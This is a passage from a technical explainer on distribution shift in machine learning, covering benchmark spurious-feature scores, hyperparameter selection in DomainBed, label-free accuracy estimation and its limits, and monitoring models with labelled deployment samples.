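|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, photographs of faces | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG, objects and backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three conditions, and MultiNLI fails the third. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, which helps explain why its results disagree with those on Waterbirds. Accuracy differs between the groups in NICO++, but a spurious feature does not seem to be the main reason. Averaging results from NICO++ and Waterbirds would therefore combine measurements of different things.

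Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that does best on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of the developer's own data. This rule gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, usually by about a point or less, so the evidence for it is modest. Again, calculating $K$ requires someone to have identified and recorded the feature.

### Choosing settings before the shift

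A training method that resists spurious features helps little if the developer chooses its settings using a score that those features raise. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz examined this problem when they compared ordinary training with specialised methods. Their software, DomainBed, treats each source of data as a separate domain. It trains on all domains but one, tests on the remaining one, and tries the same number of settings for each method.

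They compared three ways of choosing the settings. The first uses held-out examples from all the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and chooses the settings that work best on the omitted domains. The third uses labelled examples from the test domain, which a developer would not normally have, and allows only 20 evaluations on them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the test domains.

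| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimization, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One omitted training domain at a time | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| The test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. But on Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training by almost 12 points when they chose settings by checking results on the test domain. They could not identify those settings using held-out examples from the training domains. Because they checked the test domain 20 times, the score no longer measured performance on an unseen domain.

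Leaving out a training domain did worse than ordinary validation, although it seems closer to real use. Most of the difference came from Colored MNIST. Without it, the average for ordinary training would have been 69.5% with ordinary validation and 68.7% with a domain left out.

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested a rule that combines ordinary validation with validation on omitted training domains. The rule kept the 16 settings out of 64 with the best ordinary validation scores, then chose the one with the best and most even results on omitted domains. Zaveri developed the rule on two image datasets and fixed it before testing it on 14 domains from two other datasets. It beat ordinary validation by an average of 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0, and did worse in nine of the 14 domains. The interval is too wide to show that the rule and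 ordinary validation are equally good. Leaving out domains also takes more computation, because three training domains require three training runs for each setting.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes that a more carefully tuned version of ordinary training has beaten the leading specialised methods on DomainBed. It also proves, however, that ordinary training on pooled data is not the best choice when the relation between inputs and labels differs between domains and an example's domain can be identified.

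Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of data such as video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods bring only marginal gains, but some of their results are more favourable. In diagnosing motor faults, the best method reached 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ordinary training. However, the method that came first on one set of kitchen videos, about five points above ordinary training, came last on motor faults, so a developer could not have relied on the video results to choose a method for motors.

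### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled data from actual use. Some methods use a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, to estimate its accuracy on such data. *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (2023) describes a method based on a confidence threshold:

1. Adjust the classifier's confidences so that, on labelled held-out data, they match its accuracy on average.
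2. Find the threshold at which the share of held-out examples with higher confidence equals the held-out accuracy.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled examples.
4. Report the share of them above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

For example, suppose a classifier gets eight of ten held-out examples right, with these confidences:

| Data | Confidences |
|---|---|
| Held-out, labelled | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.51 |
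| Deployment, unlabelled | 0.96, 0.90, 0.83, 0.71, 0.64, 0.59, 0.57, 0.55, 0.52, 0.45 |

Eight of the ten held-out examples are above a threshold of 0.60. Five of the deployment examples are above it, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) also describes a simpler method, which uses the average confidence as the estimate and gives 67% for the same data. The unlabelled data doesn't show which estimate is closer to the true accuracy.

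Other methods compare the answers of several models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the share of examples on which two models give the same answer, which doesn't require labels. When accuracies before and after a shift follow a straight line, agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to follow nearly the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data from held-out accuracy. If the line has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5 on the probit scale, a model with 90% held-out accuracy should score about 78% on the new data.

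These methods can fail badly when the models share a shortcut. Suppose a model classifies Colored MNIST images by colour alone and is 85% confident in every answer, which matches its accuracy on the training distribution. When the colours are reversed, it is still 85% confident, but only 10% of its answers are right. A second model that uses the same rule will agree with it on every image.

### Why every such method needs an assumption

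No improvement in these methods can remove the problem completely. Take a task with two labels and a model that is right on a share $a$ of the deployment cases. Now imagine a second world with the same training data and the same deployment inputs, but with every deployment label reversed. The model's accuracy there is $1-a$. A method without deployment labels receives identical data in both worlds, so it must give the same estimate $e$. In at least one of them, the error of the estimate is

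$$\max\big(|e-a|,\;|e-(1-a)|\big)\geq\left|a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

If $a$ is 90%, the estimate is off by at least 40 points in one of the two worlds. Adding more unlabelled data does not help.

It is unlikely that every label will reverse, but smaller changes cause the same problem. If the lender in the earlier example starts counting four missed months as a default instead of three, the applications may look exactly as before. Any estimate of the model's accuracy based only on the applications will then stay the same, even though the actual accuracy has changed.

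An estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what the shift leaves unchanged. The threshold method assumes that the relation between confidence and correctness stays the same. *SIMSHIFT* (2025) explains that importance weighting can work without deployment labels if $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, because developers can then estimate the weights from the inputs alone. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) instead assumes that only the frequency of each label changes, and for each new batch it picks the model with the highest predicted accuracy.

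Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both changes in the inputs and past decisions that determine which outcomes anyone observes, as with the lender's rejected applicants. On a database of intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true loss than those of methods that corrected for only one of these problems. The method still relies on assumptions, including that the recorded features account for which cases have labels.

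### Labelled samples from deployment

The most direct solution is to label a random sample of cases from actual use. The sample comes from the deployment distribution $\mathcal{Q}$, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the deployment error, and nobody has to identify the shift or guess the feature. With 1,000 labelled cases, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. Such a sample can be far more informative than 10,000 examples from a different distribution.

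The sample has to include cases that seem unproblematic. The earlier disease test flagged 116 of 1,000 people, including 18 who were sick, and missed two other sick people. Checking everyone it flagged gives the precision but doesn't reveal the two it missed. The developer could also check a random tenth of the 884 people it cleared and count each of them ten times. But that sample would include a missed case only about a fifth of the time, so measuring rare misses takes many more labels.

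Shin and Kim (2026) warn in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that checking only the cases in which the model has low confidence leaves confident mistakes unnoticed. They combine confidence with a measure of how unusual an image's internal features are for the class the model has chosen. In 382 of 385 comparisons under shifted conditions, the combined measure separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone. It can help staff decide which cases to review first, but the developer still needs a random sample to estimate accuracy.

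Results from one sample apply only to the place and period it came from, so developers have to repeat the check for others. For example, the cutoffs for Epic's updated sepsis model did not carry over from one health system to another. A hospital that changes its scanners or starts treating different patients would also need new measurements.

Frequent checks can give earlier warnings but are less precise. With 100 labelled cases a week, the margin for one week is almost 14 points, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% could easily go unnoticed. Combining ten weeks reduces the margin to 4.3 points but delays the warning. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If each weekly check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%.

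For some tasks, the true labels arrive late. A lender has to wait months to learn whether a customer has repaid, and the model may have got worse in the meantime. Developers can also watch for changes in the inputs, which requires no labels and gives a faster warning. But some changes in the inputs are harmless, and a new definition of the label may not affect the inputs.

The labelled cases are also useful for retraining the model. If developers train on all of them, they no longer have an independent test of the new version, so they need to keep some of each new sample out of training.
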